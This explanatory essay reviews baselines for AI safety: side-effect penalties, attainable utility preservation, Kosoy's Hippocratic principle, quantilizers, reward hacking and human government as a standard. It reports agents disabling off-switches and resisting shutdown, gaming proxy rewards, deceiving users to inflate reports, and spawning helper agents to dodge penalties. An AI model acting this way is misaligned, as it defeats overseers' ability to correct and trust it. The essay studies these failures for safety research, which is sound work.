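With the starting-state baseline, the agent compares the world with how it was when the agent began. In one example, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry person, who will eat it unless the agent intervenes. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the person has eaten, the starting state can't be restored, and the agent incurs a penalty for a meal it had nothing to do with. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, which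 Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing since it was switched on. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. A second conveyor belt shows what goes wrong instead:

1. A vase is moving along the belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off.
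2. The agent takes the vase off and collects the reward.
3. In the world where the agent did nothing, the vase breaks. The real world still contains an intact vase, so the two worlds differ, and the agent incurs a penalty at every step.
4. The agent puts the vase back on the belt. It breaks, the worlds match again and the penalties stop.

Suppose the penalty is 2 per step and 15 steps remain. If the agent leaves the vase in safety, it loses 30 and finishes with 20. If it puts the vase back, which takes three steps, it loses only 6 and finishes with 44. Putting the vase back is called offsetting, and here it undoes the rescue that was the task's only purpose.

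*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent it. At each step, the agent compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Under this baseline, the agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt. At the next step, the vase is also safe in the baseline world, so leaving it off the belt brings no further penalty.

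The stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. When an agent places a vase on a moving belt, the vase is at first intact in both the real world and the baseline, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent simulates both worlds some way into the future, doing nothing further in either, and compares the results.

Turner and colleagues use an off-switch to show how much this can matter. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the penalty is based on the agent's ability to stay on. With their discount factor of 0.996, that ability is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step, because it could still disable the switch at the second step. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore 1 when compared with waiting one step, but would be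 250 when compared with actual shutdown.

### Measuring the distance between two worlds

The simplest deviation measure, unreachability, is how hard it would be to get from the current state to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred more.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in the first version of their 2018 paper, considers all the states the agent might want to reach. The reachability $R(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ is close to 1 if the agent can get there quickly and 0 if it can't get there at all. For each state $y$, the loss of reachability compared with the baseline is

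$$\ell(y) = \max\{0,\; R(s'_t; y) - R(s_t; y)\},$$

and relative reachability is the average of $\ell(y)$ over all states. If an action puts a quarter of the states permanently out of reach, and the rest remain as easy to reach as before, the penalty is at most 0.25. Breaking more vases puts more states out of reach and costs more.

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$ and penalises changes in how well it could pursue them:

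$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward of type $R_i$ the agent could expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The auxiliary rewards can be random because damage such as a broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have specified. In the experiments, as few as five random reward functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour, which supports this intuition.

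The absolute value bars penalise gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalise gains to discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown. If people are about to shut an agent down, preventing it leaves the agent with more abilities than it would have had by doing nothing, which counts as a gain relative to the baseline. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

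AUP divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, then multiplies the result by a weight $\lambda$. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 but ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary ability to zero. The divided penalty is then 1, so the agent's net reward for finishing is $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finishes. A designer can't tell from this calculation how far $\lambda$ can fall below 1 before side effects begin.

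### What happened in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes and scored them from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the best. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Relative reachability scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and nearly 1 with the other two baselines. With the vase, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, and the standard discounted version of relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline. So in both worlds, a penalty with a badly chosen baseline did much worse than no penalty. Every penalty they tried with the stepwise baseline did well on the vase.

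Whether an agent offsets also depends on the deviation measure. A version of relative reachability that ignored how long it takes to reach a state, and counted only losses, did not produce offsetting even with the inaction baseline. That version does not penalize taking a vase off a belt, because the agent can always put it back.

In a third test world, the task requires an irreversible act. The agent must push a box out of its way, either into a corner, from which nobody can recover it, or sideways, by taking a slightly longer route. Unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines because it penalizes both pushes equally. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

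One limitation of these successes is that, for each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues chose the value of $\beta$ that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. A designer who had that measure outside the laboratory would have little need for the penalty.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds. They kept AUP the same and changed only its baseline:

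| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't push a crate irreversibly into a corner | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Don't bump into a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Don't disable the off-switch | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Don't put a rescued vase back on the belt | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Don't stop a pallet on its way to a person | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The off-switch result for the starting-state baseline is less certain than the others. Krakovna and colleagues found that none of their agents with starting-state penalties disabled the switch, so the result depends on more than the baseline. The agents in the table also planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world. An AUP agent that learned without such a model disabled the switch.

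*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced more complex test environments and said that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before they could be used in large, changing ones. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks in large random worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce complicated patterns. With only one random auxiliary reward function, the agent could complete its task and avoid many side effects. This was an advance on tiny grids, although SafeLife's rules are still simple.

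### When the agent should undo what it has done

The stepwise baseline removes all incentive to offset, which is sometimes a mistake. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go to the shop. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so it has no reason to go back. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the agent never left home and the vase is intact, so it has a reason to close the door.

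Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended running the baseline from the start after all. They also derived the penalty from a simpler idea, that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same world. The agent gets extra reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks. On its own, this would encourage it to seize the sushi in case a later task required sushi. So the agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that an imaginary agent which had followed the baseline could also complete it. In a world without chance, the credit for task $i$ is

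$$V_i(s_t, s'_t) = \min\left(V_i(s_t),\, V_i(s'_t)\right).$$

If the agent could finish the task in three steps and the imaginary agent would need five, the agent gets only the credit it would get for finishing in five. It therefore gains nothing by improving on the default, for example by saving the sushi when it would have been eaten anyway.

They also defined interference exactly. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the extra reward left, some policy earns more than the baseline policy. They proved that their method creates no such incentive in deterministic environments.

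Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why the agent should close the door it opened but leave the rescued vase intact. Opening the door was a means to the task, while saving the vase was its purpose, a distinction that no baseline of the time made.

According to Lindner and colleagues, Krakovna and colleagues responded in 2020 by allowing offsetting but rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to protect the result may also make the agent ignore the result's own side effects. They add that some tasks never reach a finished state, and that an agent that keeps receiving rewards after it has finished has a new reason to avoid being switched off. They propose using a causal graph, a map of what causes what, to forbid the agent from undoing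 the consequences of its goal while letting it undo everything else. They leave the problem open for tasks with no distinct goal state.

Naiff and Goel would allow an agent to offset its effects within a short window. Closing a door a minute after opening it is considerate, but reversing a change from years ago could do severe harm, because people may have made plans that depend on that change. This limit seems sensible, though the agent could still put the vase back on the belt within a short window.

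### When doing nothing is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues argue that inaction is not always a safe baseline, since a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline is especially prone to this problem because it compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The ordinary inaction baseline has the same problem if the AI takes over from a human while the car is already moving. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed the problem in 2018. On a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash, so a penalty based on that baseline would not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

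Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that the baseline policy is meant to represent what happens by default and need not be safe. Bad outcomes under it don't count as side effects, because the agent didn't cause them. This is convincing for a cleaning robot that stands still while a shelf collapses across the room, but much less so for a driver, because a driver who lets go of the wheel has caused the crash. Following the road would be a better default for the car, but that default relies on knowledge of driving and brings the baseline close to a trusted human's policy.

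A related flaw of inaction rollouts is that they assume the agent acts once and then stops. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent considering a jump could not include the landing when calculating the penalty.

Inaction can also be wrong when the agent isn't in control of anything. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses gridworlds based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who fell in. The agent gets a reward for reaching a goal and a small penalty at each step, but no explicit reward for rescuing anyone. Its side-effect penalty uses the stepwise inaction baseline and random auxiliary rewards, as AUP does, but counts only losses.

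In one layout, the occupied vat stands on the direct route. With no penalty, the agent smashed through it and freed the person by accident 98.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% with the penalty. In three other layouts, the penalised agent rescued the person in at most 0.2% of cases. Adding a term for how the agent's action changes the other person's prospects raised the rate above 99% in all four. The penalty had worked as designed, because it counts smashing a vat as a permanent change and leaving a person inside as no change. To get the agent to rescue the person, Tong and colleagues had to add some concern for people, the kind of value that a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

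### Paralysis, and changes of the wrong kind

Lindner and colleagues argue that inaction baselines reward paralysis in a chaotic world, where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. If walking around changes next month's weather, then every ordinary action takes the world far from the baseline. A heavy penalty keeps the agent still, while a penalty light enough to let it move no longer prevents real damage. The problem is worse for agents that predict better, because they can foresee more of the differences they make.

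Their suggested remedy goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein. A penalty could compare the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline's actions, instead of comparing the actual course of events with one imagined course. Disturbances the agent didn't cause would then average out. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that did this.

Measuring only the size of a change doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it produces compared with an idle plant. It might choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a larger amount of oxygen. No setting of $\lambda$ fixes this, since a high value closes the plant and a low value leaves the risk of poison. The penalty would also discourage the AI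 from using a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air if it discovered one. Designers can choose auxiliary rewards that distinguish oxygen from poison, but this requires them to specify what they value, which they had hoped to avoid.

Naiff and Goel point out a loophole that grows with the agent's abilities. Relative reachability and AUP measure only what the agent itself can do, so an agent that must not gain power could build a second agent, outside its control, and let that one gain power instead. Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables is less vulnerable because it describes the state of the world, regardless of who changed it. Naiff and Goel also worry that the agent can lower its penalty by changing its model of the world rather than its behaviour, because it uses that model to compute both the baseline and its distance from the baseline.

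Most of this work predates AI agents built on language models. Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt AUP to these agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for a proposed action and for a cautious default, such as deferring or doing nothing. The penalty's weight rises after a bad outcome and falls after a good one, so nobody has to guess it in advance. In a coding test, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that the experimenters had made hostile. In a set of text-based games, the method greatly reduced ethical violations while preserving the agent's reward.

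Their guarantee limits the long-run rate of bad outcomes, which suits errors that people can tolerate a few times, but not a one-time disaster. It also requires that always falling back on the default does little harm. Deferring to a human meets that condition in most office work, but may not in a car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour.

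## What the human would have done unaided

Some researchers use what the user would have done without the AI's help as the baseline, rather than inaction. The user may be slow or clumsy, but the AI must leave her no worse off, by her own standards, than if she had acted alone.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, proposed a formal version of this baseline in March 2021, called the Hippocratic principle. Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes explains it in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. The principle requires that, on average and according to the user's beliefs, the system does at least as well as the user would have done alone. Kosoy argues that the principle implies that someone who already has a Hippocratic AI should expect running it to be at least as good as continuing to think about other designs.

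Kosoy's formula considers many possible universes, each with its own user and its own dynamics. Slightly simplified in notation, it requires that for every event $T$ at which somebody might measure the result,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{user},\upsilon}[V_\upsilon(T)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{AI},\upsilon}[V_\upsilon(T)]\big)_+\Big]\leq\epsilon.$$

Here $\upsilon$ is a universe drawn from the AI's prior $\zeta$, and $V_\upsilon(T)$ is the value of the world at $T$ from the user's point of view. The first inner expectation assumes that the user acts alone, and the second assumes that the AI follows its own policy. The subscript $+$ turns negative numbers into zero, and $\epsilon$ is a small allowance.

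Because of that subscript, the formula is stricter than a comparison of averages. Suppose there are two equally likely universes, and the AI improves matters by 10 points in one and worsens them by 4 in the other. On average it gains 3 points, but Kosoy's formula counts only the loss. The expected shortfall is therefore 2, and the AI fails unless $\epsilon$ is at least 2. Within a single universe the formula still uses an average, so an AI can pass despite a small chance of ruin.

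Kosoy's verbal statement of the principle refers to the user's beliefs, but the formula averages over the AI's prior. Marklund and colleagues' warning about overconfident agents applies to any test that uses the AI's prior in this way. Kosoy does assume that the AI has some reliable information about the user's policy and preferences, and the guarantee means little without it.

Like Marklund and colleagues' definition, the principle protects only the person whose values it uses. An AI assistant helping a burglar would satisfy it as long as the burglary went no worse for him than it would have without help.

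### Handing the decision back

Kosoy's formula builds on delegative reinforcement learning, a setting she developed earlier. The AI and the human share one channel to the world, such as a keyboard, so they can take exactly the same actions. At each step the AI either acts or delegates the step to the human.

An AI that delegates every step to the user does whatever the user would have done alone. Its shortfall is zero, so it meets the Hippocratic principle but doesn't help the user. The AI can always return to this baseline and can study it by watching the user work, whereas nobody can observe the world in which the AI was never deployed.

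The original purpose of delegation was to let an AI learn safely about an unfamiliar world. Most proofs that a learning algorithm's regret stays below some limit assume either that the learner can keep starting again or that the world contains no traps. A trap is a state that makes regret grow in proportion to time, whatever the learner does afterwards. Byrnes's example is pressing a button that erases history. A learner that tries every button to find out what it does will eventually press that one.

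The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's notice *New paper* (2019) announced that Kosoy had proved a regret bound without either assumption, by letting the algorithm occasionally delegate an action to an outside advisor. As Byrnes explains it, the advisor must avoid traps and take the best action at least some of the time. The AI takes only actions that it is fairly confident the human advisor could take in the same situation, and it delegates less as it learns.

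An earlier version relied on a stronger assumption about the advisor. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, when only the advisor could see the reward, the proof assumed she was more likely to choose the best action than any other. Few people meet that standard on difficult tasks.

The Hippocratic principle makes a weaker assumption still, since it allows for a user who sometimes walks into traps. The AI may fail too, provided it is no more likely to fail than she is. Restricting the AI to actions it has seen her take doesn't ensure this. In Byrnes's illustration, the AI delegates to a user who plays a round of Russian roulette and survives. An AI with only that restriction might then sign her up for the game repeatedly. The AI also needs a limit on how much more often than the user it takes any particular action.

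### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer (2016) sets such a limit. An ordinary optimiser might consider 1,000 actions and take the best one, while a quantilizer would pick at random from the best 100. More exactly, it starts from a base policy that gives each action a probability. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones until their probabilities add up to a fraction $q$, and chooses among those in proportion to their original probabilities.

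The actions that make the cut become $1/q$ times as likely as they were, and the others drop to zero. (An action that straddles the cut-off is kept in part.) No action can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as likely, and for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\leq\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

The designer doesn't have to know what the cost is. The bound covers harms that nobody has thought of, as long as the base policy rarely causes them. Suppose the base policy causes a disaster once in 10,000 decisions:

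| $q$ | Upper limit on the quantilizer's chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 (the base policy itself) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.0001 | No protection |

These are worst cases, which occur when every disastrous action scores high enough to be among those the quantilizer chooses from. If disasters were no more common among high-scoring actions than among the rest, the chance of disaster would stay at 1 in 10,000. But designers use quantilizers because they distrust the score, and a bad score may rank disastrous actions highly.

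The table covers a single decision, but the increases multiply over a sequence. With $q = 0.1$, each action can become ten times as likely, so a sequence of three can become 1,000 times as likely. For example, a disaster might require three particular actions in a row, each of which the base policy takes 1 time in 20, independently of the others. The base policy would complete the sequence 1 time in 8,000. If each action scores in the top tenth at its step, the quantilizer takes it half the time and completes the sequence 1 time in 8.

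Quantilizing once over complete three-step plans would keep the limit at 1 in 800, but an AI that works for months can't rank every plan for the whole period in advance.

A critic of Kosoy's proposal thought the problem was worse for an AI that evaluates actions much better than people do. If such an AI placed a very high value on some distant state of the world, it could choose, at each step, whichever action led there from among those a person might plausibly take. It could thereby reach an outcome that no person would have chosen.

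### Short manoeuvres and progress reports

Kosoy replied that her own protocol doesn't aim at a distant goal. In Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, the user works on a hard task and keeps reporting how likely she is to succeed or fail within the next hour, the next day and so on if the AI gives her no more help. By watching her, the AI learns what she tends to do and how she later judges the results.

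In Byrnes's example, the user reports a 99% chance of not failing in the next hour. If she is well calibrated, her own behaviour leads to a trap in that hour at most 1% of the time. The AI draws five random samples from its model of what she might do in the hour, and follows the one it expects to leave her most optimistic. The chance that at least one of the five contains a trap is at most 5%, so the AI's chance of falling into one is also at most 5%.

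The AI proceeds only if the benefits outweigh the rise from 1% to 5%, which would otherwise seem to violate the principle. Suppose the user alone has a 20% chance of eventual success. If the 5% of bad cases all end in failure, her chance in the other 95% must rise to just over 21% for her to come out ahead. The AI then performs its manoeuvre and hands control back to her. Her new report shows whether her prospects have improved, and the cycle can begin again.

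The manoeuvres are short to make the user's reports more reliable. An AI that tries to make the user optimistic might deceive or drug her, which Kosoy counts as failure. Real success on a hard task is rare, so over the whole task most apparent successes could be corrupted reports. But the user expects to be neither successful nor ruined within the next hour, so if she gives a good report at the end of it, she is probably still in a fit state to give one.

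The reports also offer some protection against dependence. The user estimates her chances without further help, so an AI that left her unable to manage alone would get a worse report, provided she noticed. A comparison that counted the AI's future help in its favor would not reflect that dependence.

Kosoy later said her first account of the protocol was not entirely right and offered a better version. She meant the protocol to show that the principle is feasible, and thought better strategies might exist. She also argued that the principle gives an AI little opportunity to resist correction. To resist, the AI would need a strategy that stayed close to what the user would do anyway and still ended in the user's approval, and Kosoy thought such a strategy was unlikely to exist.

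Making an AI safe in this way limits its performance. In chess, the AI could repeatedly find a short line of play that leads to a position the user recognises as good but would need luck to reach. It would then play much better than the user but worse than it could without the constraint. Kosoy accepted that such an AI might lose to an unaligned one with no constraints. The critic worried that so many of a strong engine's best moves look good to people for the wrong reasons that the AI could learn little from human approval. Kosoy answered that a person can trust a move without understanding it if she knows how the machine found it, for instance by searching every continuation.

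Byrnes agrees that the system would be no more dangerous than the user alone if its predictions of her actions and judgements were accurate, but he doubts anyone can get such predictions safely. To predict what a person writing about alignment will type next, and where her idea will lead, the AI must already have had the idea. He expects that having such ideas requires a learning process that pursues understanding as a goal, and such a process might seize control of its own off-switch to keep learning.

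Kosoy compares her approach to cryptography, where a proof can rule out every attack within its assumptions without listing them all. The comparison is fair, but cryptographers have tested their assumptions against determined opponents for decades, and nobody has similar experience with assumptions about how a superhuman learner forms its predictions.

Kosoy's guarantee also covers only the AI's intended output, so it would not apply if the AI exploited a bug in its operating system to send messages over the internet. She has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

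### Reward hacking as doing worse than a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same kind of baseline to define reward hacking, in which an AI scores well on the reward its designers wrote down but badly on what they wanted. The written reward $\tilde R$ is a proxy for the true reward $R$. A definition has to specify which proxies are reasonable, because an agent told to maximise the exact opposite of the true reward isn't reward hacking. It also has to specify how bad the result must be, since mediocre work isn't reward hacking either.

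A base policy settles both matters. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward, with correlation $r > 0$, across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R),$$

where $J(\pi, R)$ is the average discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $R$.

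One of the test environments is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with many human drivers. The true reward is negative total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. But an agent that optimises average speed parks its cars across the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway flows freely and everyone else waits indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the problem did not show up in the correlation.

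Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the agent for straying from the base policy. They measure the distance with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right],$$

where $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. If the agent does only things that the base policy sometimes does, its gain in true reward is at least

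$$\frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $G$ is its gain in proxy reward. Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. Take $G = 0.9$ and $\chi^2 = 1$. With a correlation of 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.3, the bracket is negative, and the agent could be doing damage while its proxy score climbs.

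Developers of chatbots already use a related penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, when they train a model on human ratings. It compares the probabilities of individual actions. One weakness that Laidlaw and colleagues find is that KL divergence rises slowly for very unlikely behaviour. An agent that always gives a response the base policy would give 1 time in 1,000 has a KL divergence of 6.9. If the base policy would give that response 1 time in a million, the KL divergence only doubles, while the square root of the chi-squared divergence rises from about 32 to 1,000.

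The other weakness, similar to the problem with repeated quantilizing, is that small differences from the base policy can add up over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, an agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes almost the same actions, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Comparing the states that the two policies reach, rather than their actions, reveals the difference.

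They tested both penalties in five environments. The figures below are median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better. In the chatbot test, a larger and more robust reward model stood in for the true reward.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
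| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its base policy, and the traffic agent's result was about 25 times as bad. With the chi-squared penalty, the agents beat the base policy in all five environments. In the gridworld, the penalized agent also beat the one trained on the true reward, so the last column isn't a strict upper bound. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing states.

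A mediocre base policy can limit how well an agent performs. In the pandemic simulation, the chi-squared agent closed only about a ninth of the gap between the base policy and the agent trained on the true reward, compared with about six-sevenths in glucose control.

As in Krakovna and colleagues' gridworld tests, the results make the penalties look somewhat better than they are, because each figure uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. But Laidlaw and colleagues report that the chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of weights, which makes it less risky to choose a weight without knowing the true reward.

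### When the base policy is only a prediction

Nobody has a record of what a trusted person would do in every situation, so in practice the base policy is a model that predicts that person's actions. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that the KL penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy.

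The difficulty is clearest in unfamiliar situations, where a careful predictor has little evidence about what the person would do. It has to assign some probability to many kinds of behaviour, including bad ones, and given so little evidence, this can be correct. But an agent allowed to do anything the predictor rates as moderately likely could then do things the person would never do.

Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but training a language model with reinforcement learning gave them some evidence that the theory is relevant in practice. They propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Under the second rule, uncertainty about whether the person would take an action counts against taking it. Kosoy's delegating agent is similarly cautious. It takes only actions it is fairly confident the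 human could take, and otherwise hands over to the human.

A prediction of human behaviour may be accurate for the people studied but wrong for others. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, object to training AI before deployment to match observed human behaviour. The people whom developers observe are not a random sample of those the AI will affect. Some refuse to take part, and those who do take part tend to agree with whatever they are asked or to favour the first option on a list. Researchers also can't observe everything that influences a decision. Collecting more data reduces ordinary sampling error but doesn't reduce these biases.

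Rodemann and colleagues add that people are fairly good at stating rational principles but rather bad at acting on them. They would rather align AI with explicit principles, or use observations of people to correct it after deployment. They also fear that an AI fitted to human behaviour will overlook whatever people don't notice or don't find useful, which would be a particular loss in science.

These objections are strongest when human behaviour is the target. When it is a floor that the AI must not fall below, it only has to be tolerable, and even a biased floor can prevent disasters. But the floor must be based on what the person using the AI would do unaided. A medical AI whose base policy came from specialists at a teaching hospital guarantees little to a rural nurse, whose unaided decisions, equipment and patients are all different. Kosoy's protocol avoids that mistake by learning from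 the actual user, but it still depends on the user's reports, and people misjudge their own prospects.

### Whether this deserves the name "alignment"

In the discussion of Byrnes's post, one participant suggested grading alignment instead of treating it as all or nothing. An AI with "good alignment" helps a person work faster and better while doing nothing more dangerous than she would have done without it. An AI with "even better alignment" tries to maximise some synthesis of its operator's preferences. The participant would have celebrated a sure way to build the first kind of AI, partly because such assistants would help alignment researchers build the second.

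Another participant replied, half-jokingly, that the first grade was only safety for systems that imitate humans or perform worse than them. The response was a thought experiment about an exact copy of someone's brain. It would be odd to deny that the copy is aligned with the original person, and a quantilizer based on her behaviour seems to belong in the same category. The quantilizer could also perform modestly better than she does, and work much faster.

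Speed complicates the comparison. Suppose a person takes 100 actions a day and one action in 100,000 is a disaster, so she causes a disaster about once in 1,000 days. A copy of her that is just as careful but works a thousand times as fast causes about one a day. Kosoy's formula would capture this difference if both worlds were measured at the end of the same week. A limit on the probability that each action causes a disaster would not, because the copy's risk per action is the same as hers.

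The two participants nearly agreed on the substance. The sceptic accepted that a quantilizer is safe while it behaves like a slightly lucky human, but argued that with stronger optimisation it could become an unaligned intelligence that picks whichever human-like behaviour suits its purposes. The defender suggested that confidence in the system's alignment might fall as $q$ does, and didn't personally favour quantilizers.

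A third participant thought alignment should be about values, so only the second grade counts as alignment. On that view, methods that keep an AI within the bounds of human behaviour could still help people build aligned systems later, provided the people in control kept their own values throughout.

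## Human government as the standard, and the objections to it

Some people would use human government as the baseline for an AI that could reshape a whole society. They would consider the AI's outcomes acceptable if they were at least as good as those of a world that humans govern. One person's unaided actions are a poor baseline for such an AI, because no single person would have reshaped a whole society.

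Human government is a less demanding standard than it sounds, because humans often govern badly and the reference distribution includes wars and famines as well as good decades. An AI could meet the standard without ending war if humans would have kept fighting anyway. But a world that humans govern may also contain advanced AI that works for them, which could make the standard far higher than one based on a world without AI.

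### Which humans, governing how

The most natural reading of this standard is that today's institutions continue, including elected governments, dictatorships, courts, central banks and whatever these turn into. A second version uses existing law and human rights as a list of conditions, and an AI passes if it breaks no law and violates nobody's rights. This version doesn't require a forecast of how a human-run world would have gone, but it allows futures that are lawful and miserable, and it does not settle what happens when the law changes.

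An AI could also be compared with one randomly chosen person whose values shape the future, or with a single ruler who used AI to take control. Both are much lower standards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that futures average 70 out of 100 under present institutions, 55 when shaped by a random person, and 30 under someone who seized power. An AI that scores 50 would do better than the ruler who seized power but worse than the other two. Two people can therefore agree about what an AI will do and still disagree about whether it would govern better than "humans" if they compare it with different humans.

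### What speaks for human rule

We have thousands of years of evidence about how humans govern, some of it about appalling rulers, but no comparable evidence about AI rulers. Tom Davidson (2025) takes a dim view of human rulers in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, but he grants that the spread of human values is fairly well known. Most people want happiness, love, games and friendship, though some want awful things as well.

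Subjects can also vote a human ruler out, overthrow him or wait for him to die. In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's note, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter listed the advantages of Stalin over Clippy, an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. Stalin has to sleep, has only one body, wants people to love him and will eventually be succeeded by someone who may be kinder. Another commenter pointed out that a dictator with powerful AI might escape most of these limits, including death.

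Citizens may also have a right to make their own laws, even if somebody wiser would make better ones. This argument from legitimacy supports present institutions, or at least the democratic ones. It does not support a person who takes over the world with AI, because nobody authorised him to rule.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues add in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people have influence over institutions that depend on them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, firms need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to carry it on. Even people who have no vote can strike, emigrate or refuse to serve. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, each firm and ministry has a reason to replace its people a few at a time, and people lose influence as they lose those jobs. This can happen without any AI seeking power. The losses can also reinforce each other, since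 a state that lives on revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters who want those companies restrained.

The argument from dependence weakens the argument from experience, because nearly all the evidence about human government comes from rulers who needed their subjects. A ruler whose army, police and workforce were all AI would not need his subjects, so the history of human government would be a poor guide to what he would do.

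### A random human, and a human who has seized power

Davidson's note makes two comparisons and reaches different conclusions. The first is between a future AI and a randomly chosen human, judged by human moral standards. He expects the AI to do better because evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does in small ways. Developers, by contrast, can watch a model constantly during training and try to reward only good behaviour. The models of early 2025 already seemed to him kinder, more patient and more honest than people usually are.

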